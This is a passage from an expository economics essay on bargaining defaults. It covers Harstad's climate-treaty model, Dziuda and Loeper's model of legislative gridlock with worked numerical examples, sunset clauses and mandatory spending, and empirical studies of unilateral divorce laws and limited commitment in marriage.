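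Countries have more reason to invest if they agree on the limits beforehand, because each then keeps the energy from its own turbines. But when the treaty expires, a country's remaining turbines put it at a disadvantage in the next round. Suppose a turbine costs 1 and supplies one unit of energy in this period, and what remains of it will save 0.4 on the next period's investment. Countries should then keep building until another unit of energy is worth only 0.6 to them. But if ten countries will negotiate the next treaty from scratch, each expects to keep only a tenth of that 0.4, so under fixed limits it stops building when another unit is still worth 0.96.

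Harstad's solution is a default with very strict limits, which the countries relax once they have invested. If n countries split the surplus equally, the averaging formula weights the return at the efficient limits by 1/n and the return at the default by 1 − 1/n. The total return on a turbine at the efficient limits is 1, counting the savings in the next period. The default limits must therefore be so strict that, even with the efficient number of turbines, another unit of energy would be worth 1 to each country. A country that has built too few turbines would then do badly under the default, so it has to make concessions to get the limits relaxed. In the model, investment and emissions are then both efficient.

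Harstad points out that in his model, repeatedly promising deep cuts and then agreeing to relax them is part of the efficient arrangement, though to an outsider the countries would seem to lack willpower. The default has to be this strict only in the last period before a treaty expires. In earlier periods, the efficient limits are enough, because each country knows that its turbines will still be useful under the limits already agreed for the next period.

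A treaty that never expired would therefore not need unusually strict limits, as long as nothing unexpected happened. In practice, nobody knows what the right limits will be in fifty years. Harstad finds that fixed commitments should last longer when hold-up is severe and for less time when the future is more uncertain. But he thinks keeping the old commitments in force as the default while countries negotiate new ones is better still, because countries can then respond to new information without losing the incentive to invest.

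In international trade, the previous agreement is already the default if talks fail. When the Doha round of trade talks broke down, the existing trade agreements stayed in force. Kyoto's first commitments, by contrast, were due to end in 2012, with no agreement as the fallback. In an article from the University of Oslo, Harstad suggests that climate commitments should ideally never expire and that countries should renegotiate them often, which would make the previous agreement the default here too. That default seems to suit climate treaties for much the same reason it suits the buyer with a delivery contract. As long as the old limits are close to efficient, a country that invests keeps most of the benefit.

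Technology that other countries can copy is harder to encourage, and the more it helps them, the stricter the default limits must be. Harstad finds that no default can produce efficient investment if each of the other countries benefits as much as the investor. This agrees with the result for the buyer and seller, where contracts stop helping once half of the benefit goes to the other side.

Harstad's strict default also depends on countries complying with a treaty they have signed and not being able to simply leave it. Canada, for example, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011. If a country can leave with little penalty, its disagreement point is closer to having no treaty, however strict the limits on paper.

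Without a court, the default has to come from the parties' own behaviour. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, by Miller and Watson, studies two players who bargain at the start of every period and can rely only on each other's future conduct. What the players do after failing to agree may depend on their history, but each must be willing to carry it out. In the paper's example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, player 2 can be expected to cooperate for a period after a failure to agree, while player 1 does not. Player 2 goes along with this because refusing would lead to a worse deal later. In the agreement they reach, both cooperate, and player 2 pays player 1 for the better outcome. A treaty's old limits could serve as a default in the same way, but only if every country would rather keep to them after failed talks than break them and face the others' response.

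## A legislature whose laws stay in force until replaced

Most laws have no expiry date and stay in force until the legislature replaces them, so in most democracies the previous agreement is already the default. More than half of the US federal budget, including Social Security and Medicare, continues from year to year this way. Legislators know that a law they pass today will be the default in later negotiations, and they vote accordingly. The proof that nobody gains by changing their preferences assumes that people don't look ahead like this.

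David Baron began the formal study of such legislatures in 1996. In Baron's model and most of its successors, preferences stay the same, and policy changes because different members get to propose. It is often hard to predict where policy will end up. In *Existence and Indeterminacy of Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, Anesi and Duggan (2016) show that when legislators are patient and policies differ in many respects, a continuum of equilibria lies close to any policy that meets a simple condition.

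In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper let preferences change instead, and their results are the strongest case against the previous-agreement default. They find that people disagree more often under this default than under a fixed one. Under certain conditions people never agree, and this can happen even when their preferences are very similar, if they are patient enough.

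### How the next default affects a vote

Suppose two legislators, a liberal and a conservative, vote in every period on whether public spending should be high or low. Before each vote, each legislator learns his or her current θ, a number that measures how much he or she wants high spending. High spending gives a legislator a payoff of θ in that period and low spending gives −θ, so a legislator with a negative θ prefers low spending. If both vote for the same policy, it takes effect. Otherwise, the last policy stays in force. Either way, the policy in force becomes the default for the next vote.

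The liberal always wants high spending more than the conservative does. But in a recession both may want it, and in a boom both may want to cut spending.

Let V(high) and V(low) be what a legislator expects from all later periods if the next one begins with high or low spending as the default. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the weight the legislator gives to a payoff one period later. The voting rule then follows in four steps:

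1. A legislator does better with high spending if θ + δV(high) is more than −θ + δV(low).
2. He or she therefore votes for high spending when θ is above the cutoff c = ½δ[V(low) − V(high)]. If the next default made no difference, the cutoff would be zero and everybody would vote for the policy they currently prefer.
3. The next default matters only if the two votes then conflict. In that case, a legislator gets −θ + δV(low) if the default is low spending and θ + δV(high) if it is high. By the definition of c, the difference is 2(c − θ).
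4. Suppose the votes conflict with probability q, and the legislator's average θ on those occasions is m. Then V(low) − V(high) = 2q(c − m), so c = δq(c − m).

Solving for c gives

c = −m × δq / (1 − δq)

The fraction is the expected number of future periods in which disagreement keeps today's policy in force, with later periods discounted. A legislator therefore compares a policy's value now with its value in the periods when the two legislators can't agree to change it.

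The formula averages the legislator's preference only over periods of conflict. Both legislators may want high spending most of the time, but whenever they disagree, the conservative wants low spending. He therefore defends low spending as the default, while the liberal defends high spending. Dziuda and Loeper call the size of the cutoff a legislator's partisanship because the behavior looks like blind loyalty to a party line, although each legislator is only protecting their own future interests.

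### A numerical example

In a working paper of the same title, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) give an example with a discount factor of 0.95. The liberal's θ is 1 plus a random shock, and the conservative's is 0.01 plus the same shock. A new shock is drawn each period from a standard normal distribution. Both therefore prefer high spending on average. Their preferences conflict only when the shock is between −1 and −0.01, which happens with probability 0.34.

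The working paper reports that their votes conflict with a probability of 0.77, but this figure is based on cutoffs of −1.25 for the liberal and 0.8 for the conservative, which don't satisfy the equation they are meant to solve. The correct cutoffs are about −3.44 and 1.11. With these, the votes conflict with a probability of 0.86, so the effect is stronger than the working paper claims.

With these cutoffs, the conservative votes for high spending only when his θ is above 1.11, although it would make him better off in the current period whenever his θ is above zero. His caution is justified because, once high spending is in force, the liberal agrees to cut it only if her θ is below −3.44, which happens a few times in a million votes. In 16% of periods both would currently be better off with a cut, but she almost always vetoes it because she might not be able to reverse it later.

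### Why disagreement feeds on itself

An earlier version, Dziuda and Loeper (2010), assumes a fixed number of votes, so we can calculate the cutoffs by working backwards from the last vote. That vote doesn't set the default for a later one, so both legislators vote for what they currently prefer. The next table applies this method to the same example.

| Votes left, including this one | Cutoff of the liberal | Cutoff of the conservative | Probability that the votes conflict |
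|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 10 | −0.95 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| No last vote | −3.44 | 1.11 | 0.86 |

With two votes left, each legislator expects some disagreement at the last vote and so leans slightly towards the policy he or she would want as the default then. This makes their votes conflict more often. With three votes left, a bad default is therefore likely to last longer, so each legislator leans further. If both always voted for what they currently preferred, disagreement would keep a policy in force for only about 0.47 discounted future periods, compared with 4.6 in the last row of the table.

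Complete gridlock occurs because greater patience raises the cutoffs, higher cutoffs raise q, and a higher q increases the effect of patience. If q stayed fixed below 1, the fraction in the formula would stay finite however patient the legislators were, so patience alone would not produce complete gridlock. If the conservative's average θ is −0.1 instead of 0.01, the two legislators vote against each other every time in the limit as δ approaches 1, and policy no longer responds to the economy.

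With an average of 0.01, the votes conflict at most about 97% of the time. Complete gridlock would make the default permanent, and the conservative very slightly prefers permanent high spending to permanent low spending. So he still concedes when he wants high spending badly enough.

There can also be several equilibria, because a player who expects the other to obstruct has a reason to obstruct too. Dziuda and Loeper prove that if one player always leans further in a particular direction than the other, the equilibrium with the least obstruction is the best for both. Their results don't depend entirely on this ordering. Even players with almost the same average preferences can become consistent opponents if their preferences vary independently and are occasionally very strong.

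These figures assume that legislators respond fully to the value of a future default. In the bargaining experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich, subjects responded about half as strongly as predicted. Halving both legislators' responses in the spending example lowers the probability that their votes conflict from 0.86 to about 0.45, because a weaker response also weakens the feedback. Experienced politicians may well respond more strongly than laboratory subjects, but predictions of near-total gridlock seem to depend heavily on people being as far-sighted as the model assumes.

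*How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock*, an article in the Chicago Policy Review, also infers from the model that legislators' voting records may not show what they believe. In the example, someone who saw only the votes would think the two legislators disagreed much more than they do.

### What a fixed default would change

Suppose instead that spending returns to low after each period unless both legislators vote for high spending again. Today's vote then has no effect on later defaults, so V(low) and V(high) are equal and both cutoffs are zero. Each legislator votes for the policy he or she currently prefers. The same is true if the fixed default is high spending.

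The table shows each legislator's average payoff per period in the example, with later periods discounted.

| Default | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Always low spending | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Always high spending | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| The last policy, when spending starts low | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| The last policy, once spending is high | 1.00 | 0.01 |

If spending starts low, both legislators do worse with the previous-agreement default than with either fixed default. Each would do better by giving up the veto and letting the other decide alone. The liberal would get 0.81 if the conservative made every decision, and the conservative would get 0.49 if the liberal did. Dziuda and Loeper found in the 2010 version that both legislators can gain by giving up the veto in this way. They also cite a similar result by Montagnes (2010) for financial contracts, where both sides may prefer to agree in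 advance that one of them will make all later decisions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the previous-agreement default, because the legislators can choose between only two policies and can't pay each other. So under a fixed default they have no surplus to divide, and neither can gain by claiming to want something different. Dziuda and Loeper expect their main results to hold with more policies, as long as the players can't compensate each other. But when two people divide a good, a fixed default of no deal rewards misreporting in every round, as the √x example showed. The legislature example therefore shows that a moving default can prevent useful changes, but not that a fixed default would make people honest about how to share the gains.

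### Defaults tied to the state of the economy

A fixed default that suits a boom may be wrong for a slump, so Dziuda and Loeper also consider defaults that depend on the state of the economy but not on how anybody voted. If one player always leans further than the other in the same direction, some default of this kind gives the two players a total payoff at least as large as the previous-agreement default does.

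To see why, first consider periods when both players currently want the same policy. They always choose it if their votes can't affect the default, but one of them may veto it if the default is the previous agreement. When their current preferences conflict, the default stays in force under either system. Suppose that during slumps, the previous agreement would be high spending in 70% of these conflicts. A lottery that made high spending the default in 70% of slump periods would do equally well on average. Always using the better of the two policies as the default in slumps would do at least as well as the lottery, and the same reasoning applies to booms.

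This result concerns the total, so one of the players may still lose. It also requires someone to choose the right default for each state. If they can choose only one default for all states, the previous-agreement default sometimes does better. For example, if slumps and booms both last a long time, legislators who agree to raise spending at the start of a slump have a suitable default until it ends. This advantage is small in the example that Dziuda and Loeper calculate, and they expect it to be small in general. It can outweigh the harm from obstruction only when the players seldom disagree, and the default then seldom matters.

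Many countries already tie policies to economic or demographic figures. Total spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically with the number of people out of work, and governments often link the level of benefits to inflation. Dziuda and Loeper also mention Dutch pensions, which depend on the returns of the pension fund, and French and Swedish pensions, which depend on life expectancy. Such policies can adjust to new circumstances without a new vote, so legislators have less reason to worry about the old level staying in place.

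### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If every law on a subject must have such a clause, the default is effectively fixed at whatever applies without the law. Legislators can then agree to a temporary measure without worrying that it will become permanent.

People usually defend sunset clauses as a way to make legislatures review their laws and agencies regularly. In 2011, Dziuda and Loeper counted 24 US states with laws that automatically close certain agencies, boards or commissions after some time. They argue that such clauses also make agreement easier, because today's decision no longer sets tomorrow's default.

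Sunset clauses are less common in federal law. A surcharge that helped pay for the Vietnam War had a two-year clause, the 2001 tax cuts had a ten-year one, and many provisions of the USA Patriot Act had a four-year one. The British income tax expires every year, and Parliament has to renew it. About a third of the US federal budget is discretionary, which means its default is zero.

Sunset clauses can help both sides but are rare, perhaps partly because their benefits depend on when legislators adopt them. In the spending example, suppose spending is still low and the liberal and the conservative consider making every increase expire after one period. The liberal's average payoff would rise from 0.64 to 0.81 and the conservative's from 0.13 to 0.80, so both should accept. But once high spending is in force, the liberal already gets 1.00 and would lose by accepting the clause. They would therefore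 have to agree on it before they pass the first increase.

Dziuda and Loeper warn that each side in a legislature may want a different permanent default on issues such as gun laws or income tax. Negotiating over which default to adopt could then create the same kind of obstruction as negotiating over policy.

### Who has to agree

The problem arises because two people with different preferences must both consent to a change. If a simple majority can pass any change, the legislator in the middle decides every vote. She can always reverse a policy later, so she has no reason to protect a default and votes for what she currently prefers. But many legislatures have two chambers, and a president or a constitutional court can often block what both pass. If more people must consent, change becomes harder because there are more people to persuade, and because the two whose votes decide the outcome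 are likely to be further apart, so each leans further towards his or her preferred default.

Rules that make one kind of change easier than another can have the opposite of the intended effect. Under the Byrd Rule in the US Senate, a budget provision that increases the deficit in later years may need 60% of the votes, while one that reduces it needs only a simple majority. Dziuda and Loeper illustrate this with an example of three legislators and a discount factor of 0.9. Any two legislators can adopt a low deficit, but returning to a high one requires all three. The middle legislator's preference for a low deficit averages −0.5, and the strictest legislator's averages 0.3.

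With a simple majority for every change, the deficit would be high 69% of the time. If legislators voted for what they currently preferred, the stricter rule would reduce this to 55%. But when they look ahead, the rule raises it to 99.96%. In a good year the middle legislator would like to reduce the deficit, but she refuses because the strictest legislator might never let it rise again. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) develops this point, finding that strategic voting works against any bias in the voting rule. It concludes that earlier research overestimated the effect of fiscally conservative budget procedures.

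A couple cannot settle disagreements by majority vote, so spouses are in the same position as the two legislators who can each veto the other's proposals. But spouses can compensate each other more easily than legislators can. For example, one spouse might accept a move in return for a say in the next one.

### Choosing a worse policy because it is easier to repeal

Legislators who can't adopt a sunset clause may look for other ways to make a policy temporary. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) shows that legislators may deliberately choose a policy that is worse for everybody than an available alternative.

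Suppose there is a wasteful way to raise spending that gives each legislator 1 less per period than the efficient way. Judging only by current payoffs, the liberal would want to repeal the wasteful version 31% of the time (whenever the shock is below −0.5) and the efficient version only 16% of the time. The conservative may therefore accept the wasteful version in a recession and refuse the efficient one. In the model of Austen-Smith and colleagues, both legislators can be better off overall when the wasteful policy is available, because without it they would often enact no policy at all.

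Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some American Republicans opposed a carbon tax, although economists of left and right tend to prefer such taxes to detailed regulation of power plants. The conservative commentator Jim Manzi wrote in 2008 that a carbon tax would probably be a "one-way door". They also cite evidence that governments reducing a deficit keep spending cuts for longer than tax increases. Even if spending cuts do less economic harm, a liberal might prefer a tax increase because conservatives will help to repeal it later.

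The model predicts wasteful policies mainly when the economy is volatile and the parties are moderately far apart. If the parties are close, they can agree on when to repeal the efficient policy. If they are very far apart, even a wasteful policy is hard to repeal. This account seems to fit the carbon tax reasonably well, but other explanations, such as lobbying by affected industries, would predict much the same opposition.

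### When mandatory spending does better

The previous-agreement default looks much better when the main risk is a change of government rather than a change in the economy. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) study two parties that divide a fixed budget each year between a public good and payments to themselves. Discretionary spending on the public good stops unless the parties agree to it again, while mandatory spending continues at the old level until they agree to change it.

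A simplified example shows how the default can matter. Suppose the budget is 1, and spending g on the public good is worth 0.8√g to each party. A payment is worth its full amount to whoever receives it. Each year, a coin toss decides which party governs and makes a proposal, which the other party can refuse. The total value is largest when g is 0.64.

If all spending is discretionary, the party out of power gets nothing without an agreement, so it will accept almost anything. The governing party spends 0.16 on the public good and keeps 0.84. Its payoff is 1.16, and the other party's is 0.32. Now suppose 0.64 of spending on the public good is already mandatory. The party out of power has a payoff of 0.64 even if it refuses every proposal, and the governing party does best by leaving that spending alone and keeping the remaining 0.36. The payoffs are then 1 and 0.64. Since each party governs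 half the time, its average payoff rises from 0.74 to 0.82.

A governing party may introduce the larger programme if it expects to lose power at times, but not if it expects to govern forever. It would give up 0.16 this year and gain an average of 0.08 in every later year, because the programme protects it when it is out of power. If the programme then stays in place, introducing it is worthwhile when the discount factor is above 2/3.

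Bowen and her co-authors find much the same in their full model. Mandatory programmes lead to higher spending on the public good. Judged in advance, they are better for both parties if the parties are patient, power changes hands often and the parties don't differ too much in how they value the public good. Patience improves the outcome here but worsens gridlock in Dziuda and Loeper's model. Patient legislators care more about the next default in both models, but in Bowen's model they protect a policy that both parties will still want next year, while in the spending example they protect one that both may soon want to drop.

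Many budgets face both risks at once. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares rules about which spending can be mandatory and which discretionary when parties value the public good differently and may change their valuations over time. In the spending example, a mixture of the two would help. If low spending were mandatory and any increase discretionary, the default would always be low spending, so the legislators could raise spending in a recession without having to keep it high afterwards. They would get the 0.81 and 0.80 in the earlier table.

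The last agreement can also be a workable default when people can commit to tough demands. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two players who can either commit to demanding a share or remain flexible, with the old division as the default. If the old division is equal, there are equilibria in which each player nearly always demands exactly half, and the outcome approaches efficiency. A similar result holds for any old division that gives both players something.

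### Why the no-gain proof does not apply

When the conservative votes against high spending that he currently wants, he acts like someone misreporting his preferences. He votes as he would if he had no concern for the future and his θ were 1.11 lower. The previous-agreement default was meant to remove the reward for this behaviour, but in this legislature it creates that reward.

The no-gain proof is still correct, because it applies to an agreement that is efficient and stays efficient while the other party's preferences don't change. In the legislature, a new shock changes both players' preferences every period, so the old law repeatedly becomes worse for both than the alternative, and the players foresee this. The law can only set spending to high or low, so they can't agree to high spending now and low spending when the recession ends.

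The last restriction causes most of the harm. Suppose the legislators could pass a law that sets spending high whenever the shock is above about −0.5 and low otherwise. In the example, this law would give the liberal an average of 1.09 and the conservative 0.71, the largest total that any policy can achieve. No other policy could make both better off, whatever the state of the economy. Neither would therefore have anything to fear from the next shock, even with the previous agreement as the default, and they could leave the law in force permanently.

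Kosoy's couple are closer to this case than to the original legislature, because their policy can include what they will do if one of them loses a job or a parent falls ill. If they can't foresee how their tastes will change, they have no particular future default to defend. But if they expect their tastes to swing back and forth, each has a good reason to refuse exchanges that look attractive today. They could then end up in the same gridlock as the legislators, although refusing would spare them the losses in the two-good example.

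The couple could try to make the policy depend on their changing preferences, for instance by agreeing to live in the city whenever the wife prefers it strongly enough. But someone would have to judge how strongly she prefers it, and she would have a reason to exaggerate. A law tied to the unemployment rate avoids this problem because legislators can't change the rate by misstating their preferences. A conditional agreement therefore works best when it depends on something both parties can observe and neither can easily influence.

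## Marriage under consent and unilateral divorce law

Until about 1970, a spouse in most American states could get a divorce only with the other's consent or by proving fault in court, such as adultery or abuse. If the spouses disagreed, the marriage continued. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, signed a law that let either spouse end a marriage alone, and most states passed similar laws by 1985. Separation then became the default when spouses disagreed. Because the states changed their laws at different times, economists can compare them to see what happens when the default in a long relationship changes.

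Consent divorce law is only a rough example of the previous-agreement default. It kept a marriage in force unless both spouses agreed to end it, but courts did not enforce a couple's agreement about housework or spending. A spouse could also move out without a divorce, but could not remarry or take a share of the couple's assets.

### What a right to leave should change

Suppose a wife would gain the equivalent of $30,000 by leaving, and her husband would lose $50,000. If she needs his consent, she can't offer him enough to get it, so they stay married and no money changes hands. If she can leave without his consent, he can pay her to stay. They still stay married, and he pays her $40,000 if they split the $20,000 surplus equally. The next table adds the reverse case.

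| | Both must consent | Either may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wife gains $30,000 by divorce, husband loses $50,000 | They stay married | They stay married, and he pays her $40,000 |
| Wife gains $50,000 by divorce, husband loses $30,000 | They divorce, and she pays him $40,000 | They divorce |

The law affects who pays but not which couples divorce. In both cases the reform makes the wife $40,000 better off and the husband $40,000 worse off. In the first case, her default improves by $30,000 and his worsens by $50,000, and the $40,000 is half the sum of these changes. Instead of paying in cash, he could do more of the housework or agree to live near her parents.

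This is an application of the Coase theorem, which holds that who first owns a right doesn't affect how people end up using it, if they can bargain freely. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2006) list the conditions: bargaining costs nothing, the parties can transfer utility to each other, and their choices don't depend on their wealth. Stevenson and Wolfers doubt that bargaining costs nothing for couples who settle disputes by violence.

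Economists also disagree about whether a right to leave changes anything inside a marriage that continues. If spouses fully share goals, they don't bargain. If they bargain but usually respond to a quarrel by staying married and cooperating less, the right to divorce doesn't affect their disagreement point. The reform shifts power only if their disagreement point is separation, and then it favours the spouse who wants to leave more.

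### Divorce rates after the reforms

The Coase theorem predicts no change in the divorce rate. Friedberg (1998), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Raise Divorce Rates?*, tested this with state divorce rates that cover almost every American divorce during the sample period. Wolfers (2006), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, argued that earlier researchers found a large effect because they did not trace how the response changed over time. He estimated a separate effect for each two-year period after a reform and found that divorces rose sharply at first, but most of the rise disappeared within a decade.

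*Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) re-estimates the effect using a method that allows it to differ between states that reformed at different times. The table gives both sets of estimates as changes in annual divorces per 1,000 people.

| Years after the reform | Wolfers | 2026 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 3–4 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5–6 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 7–8 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 9–10 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
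| 11–12 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| 13–14 | −0.46 | −0.47 |
| 15 or more | −0.51 | −0.58 |

Wolfers's figures add up to about 1.6 extra divorces per 1,000 people over the first eight years after the reforms, and about 1.8 fewer over the next six. So the reforms may mostly have brought forward divorces that would have happened anyway. People who married under the new law may also have chosen their partners more carefully. Either way, the early rise suggests that some couples had been unable to agree on terms for a divorce that one of them wanted.

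The later fall is less certain than the early rise. In the 2026 re-estimate, the standard error grows from 0.07 in the first two years to 0.22 after fifteen years. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), which uses a regression close to Wolfers's, also reports a rise in the year of the reform and the seven years after it, and a significantly negative effect from year 11.

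In *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, Lee and Solon (2011) varied the estimation method and functional form, found Wolfers's results "extremely fragile", and concluded that the effect of the laws remains unclear. The 2026 re-estimate doesn't fully address their criticism, because it keeps Wolfers's population weights and measure of divorce. The evidence is compatible with the Coase theorem as a rough long-run guide, but too weak to confirm it.

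### Suicide and violence

A large shift of power within marriages could occur even if the divorce rate stayed stable. Stevenson and Wolfers looked for such a shift in the most distressed families, where a credible threat to leave should matter most. They compared 37 jurisdictions that introduced unilateral divorce with 14 that had never introduced it or had done so earlier.

Stevenson and Wolfers used death certificates from 1964 to 1996 to study suicide. Over the twenty years after a reform, the suicide rate among women was on average 8% to 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. The fall was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, and they found no sign of it before the reforms. They found no clear change among men. When they allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimates for women became slightly smaller and too imprecise to rule out no effect.

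Later estimates are lower. *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) estimates an average fall in female suicide of 3.8%, and cites Andrew Goodman-Bacon's 2021 estimate of 2.5%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (2026) examines whether the usual significance test is reliable for data on divorce reform and family distress, but reaches no conclusion.

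The evidence on domestic violence comes from two household surveys, with about 2,100 couples in 1976 and 3,900 in 1985. The share of wives whose husbands had been violent in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in reform states and rose by 2.5 points in the others, a difference of about a third of the average rate. But 31 states had already changed their laws by the first survey, so most couples have no pre-reform measurement. The surveys also covered only couples still living together, so the rate could have fallen because the most violent marriages had ended.

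Stevenson and Wolfers also found about 10% fewer murders of women by their partners. They warn that this decline may have started before the reforms, and it is no longer statistically significant when compared with the trend in other murders.

The effect on suicide grew while the effect on divorce faded, which they take as a sign that divorce alone did not cause the fall in suicide. But the timing is also a problem for the bargaining explanation. A new law changes the default of every existing couple at once, yet female suicide showed no clear fall for the first six years. With controls for economic and social conditions, it was 6.6% lower after seven or eight years and 16.4% lower after nineteen or more. Better matches among new couples would explain this slow decline more naturally than a sudden shift in power, though victims of abuse may also need years to use a new right.

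### Who gets the property

The value of leaving also depends on how much property a spouse would keep. Voena (2015), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, studied how couples' saving and work changed when their state introduced unilateral divorce. Where the law also required property to be divided equally, couples saved more and fewer wives had jobs. The working-paper version, *Yours, Mine and Ours*, reports that saving rose by about 20% relative to comparison states. Microeconomic Insights' summary, *Divorce laws and the economic behavior of married couples*, notes that these couples were already married.

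Voena interprets the results partly as a transfer to wives who had been getting less than half of the household's resources. A wife who could now leave with half the property had more bargaining power in the marriage and may have used it to work less outside the home. Voena considers the higher saving a distortion, because the couple would save differently if neither had to prepare for a court to divide their property. She finds that separate property or a prenuptial agreement can do better when the spouses already share fairly equally. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, today's newlyweds have more similar earning power than couples in the 1970s, so unilateral divorce may matter less to them.

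Property rules can matter even when neither spouse can divorce without the other's consent. Baigabulov (2026), in *How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor*, studied eleven states and the District of Columbia, none of which changed to unilateral divorce between 1968 and 1990. Traditionally, each spouse there kept whatever was in his or her name in a divorce, so a couple could settle the division in advance by choosing whose name to put on the house. Later reforms let a court divide the property if the spouses couldn't agree, and its decision was hard to predict.

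Baigabulov finds that both spouses then worked more. The increase for wives equalled 30% of the rise in female labour force participation between 1950 and 2019. He explains the extra work as saving against an uncertain division. Courts tended to give wives a larger share than before, but in his estimated model the reform still makes both spouses worse off, because they give up leisure and consumption throughout the marriage. A fixed equal split could have given wives the same average share with a much smaller loss of welfare.

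He reports that Voena found no similar increase from the same property reform, and he attributes the difference to her regression method, which can be biased when states reform at different times. His own results come from a working paper and cover only twelve jurisdictions, so the 30% figure needs confirmation. The argument about uncertainty seems more secure. People prepare for a default even if they never expect to use it, and an unpredictable one leaves them worse off.

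### Moving just far enough to keep a spouse

If either spouse may leave, a couple can't promise to keep the same terms whatever happens. Economists call this limited commitment. Maurizio Mazzocco's work from 2007 is a standard reference on it, and *Yours, Mine and Ours* treats the change from consent to unilateral divorce as a change to limited commitment. In its simplest form, the rule works like this:

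1. The spouses begin with the sharing rule already in force.
2. Each compares staying on those terms with leaving.
3. If both prefer to stay, the terms don't change.
4. If one would rather leave, that spouse's share rises until he or she is just willing to stay, and the other keeps the rest.
5. If no division can keep both, they divorce. Otherwise, the new terms are the starting point next time.

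The rule keeps changes small because both spouses dislike risk and prefer steady shares. If they could plan the whole marriage in advance, they would change the terms only when one of them would otherwise leave, and only by enough to prevent it.

In this example, which isn't taken from Mazzocco or Voena, a couple have 100 to spend each year while they are married and begin by splitting it equally. To keep the arithmetic simple, they consider only the current year, whereas spouses in the full models consider their whole future. The last three columns show what the wife gets if the previous agreement is the default and neither spouse can divorce without the other's consent, if the couple follow the limited-commitment rule, and if they bargain afresh each year with separation as the default. In the first and third cases, they split any surplus equally.

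| Year | Value of leaving (wife, husband) | Previous agreement | Limited commitment | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 40 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 60, 30 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 30, 40 | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| 4 | 30, 45 | 50 | 55 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 65, 40 | 52.5, after a divorce | 65, after a divorce | 65, after a divorce |

With the previous agreement as the default, the wife's better prospects in year 2 don't help her, because her husband can refuse both a divorce and a larger share for her. In year 5 they would have a total of 105 if they separated, so she buys his consent to a divorce for 12.5. With separation as the default, her share changes every year. Under the limited-commitment rule, her prospects don't affect her share until she would rather leave. After that, she keeps what she has gained until her husband would rather leave.

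The wife's incentives also differ under the three rules. If she trains for a better job so that she would do better alone, bargaining from separation gives her half of any improvement. Under limited commitment, she gains nothing from the first 20 of improvement, because leaving is worth only 30 to her and she already has 50, but she gains the full amount of any improvement beyond that. The new terms last, so even an offer that expires after a year can raise her share for many years, as can a bluff that her husband believes. Neither would help her if she needed his consent to leave.

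A couple whose default is their previous agreement, but who can each leave, need a rule for what happens when one of them wants to leave. Suppose the wife's share under the previous agreement is 50, leaving is worth 30 to the husband, and they bargain from separation whenever she would rather leave than keep that agreement. If leaving is worth 50 to her, her share stays at 50. If it is worth 51, they split a surplus of 19 equally and her share rises to 60.5. She would therefore have a strong incentive to exaggerate slightly how much leaving is worth to her. Under the limited-commitment rule her share would rise only to 51, so that rule works better with the previous-agreement default than a fresh bargain would.

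The rule suits changes in income better than changes in taste. In the full models, the couple keep the relative weight of each spouse's utility fixed, but the division can change. When a spouse's utility function changes, a fixed weight has no clear meaning until the couple choose a scale for the new function. The same problem arises with equal gains.

### The objection that a spouse could be trapped

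Some readers of Kosoy's vows worried about a spouse who wants to leave but can't get the other to agree. One had made a similar, less formal promise and called it the only vow they ever broke. Two couples therapists had failed to help, but the other spouse couldn't bear to let go, and guilt made it seem impossible to get consent while they lived together. This reader thought leaving without the other's consent should be difficult but possible.

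Kosoy replied that the vow doesn't require both spouses to want a divorce when the time comes. It requires only that divorce be part of the policy they would have chosen in advance. In her example, not marrying is worth 0 to each, and three outcomes are equally likely. In the first, the marriage is worth 1 to both. In the second, it is worth −1 to one spouse and 1/2 to the other, and in the third these values are reversed. If the couple never divorce, each expects

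(1 − 1 + 1/2) / 3 = 1/6

If they stay together only when both are happy, each expects 1/3, because divorce returns both to 0. The policy therefore includes divorce whenever either is unhappy.

She then changed the numbers so that an unhappy spouse loses only 1/2 and the other gains 1. Never divorcing is now worth 1/2 to each, compared with 1/3 for the other policy, so the vow requires the unhappy spouse to stay. She argued that without the vow, both would be worse off in expectation. In practice, she expected truly miserable marriages to almost always end under the policy, because they usually make both spouses miserable.

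In these examples, the vow keeps a couple together only when the contented spouse gains more than the unhappy one loses. The same marriages would survive under the Coase theorem, but the unhappy spouse would receive compensation. Under the vow, the unhappy spouse's only compensation is having had an equal chance of being the contented one.

The spouses may not be equally likely to become unhappy. Suppose both know at the wedding that only the wife is at risk, and that with probability 2/3 she will lose 1/2 while her husband gains 1. If they never divorced, her expected gain from marrying would be 0. The Nash solution would let her leave in three-quarters of the unhappy cases, chosen by lot. The vow thus gives more protection to the spouse at greater risk, but only if the couple recognise the risk when they make their plan.

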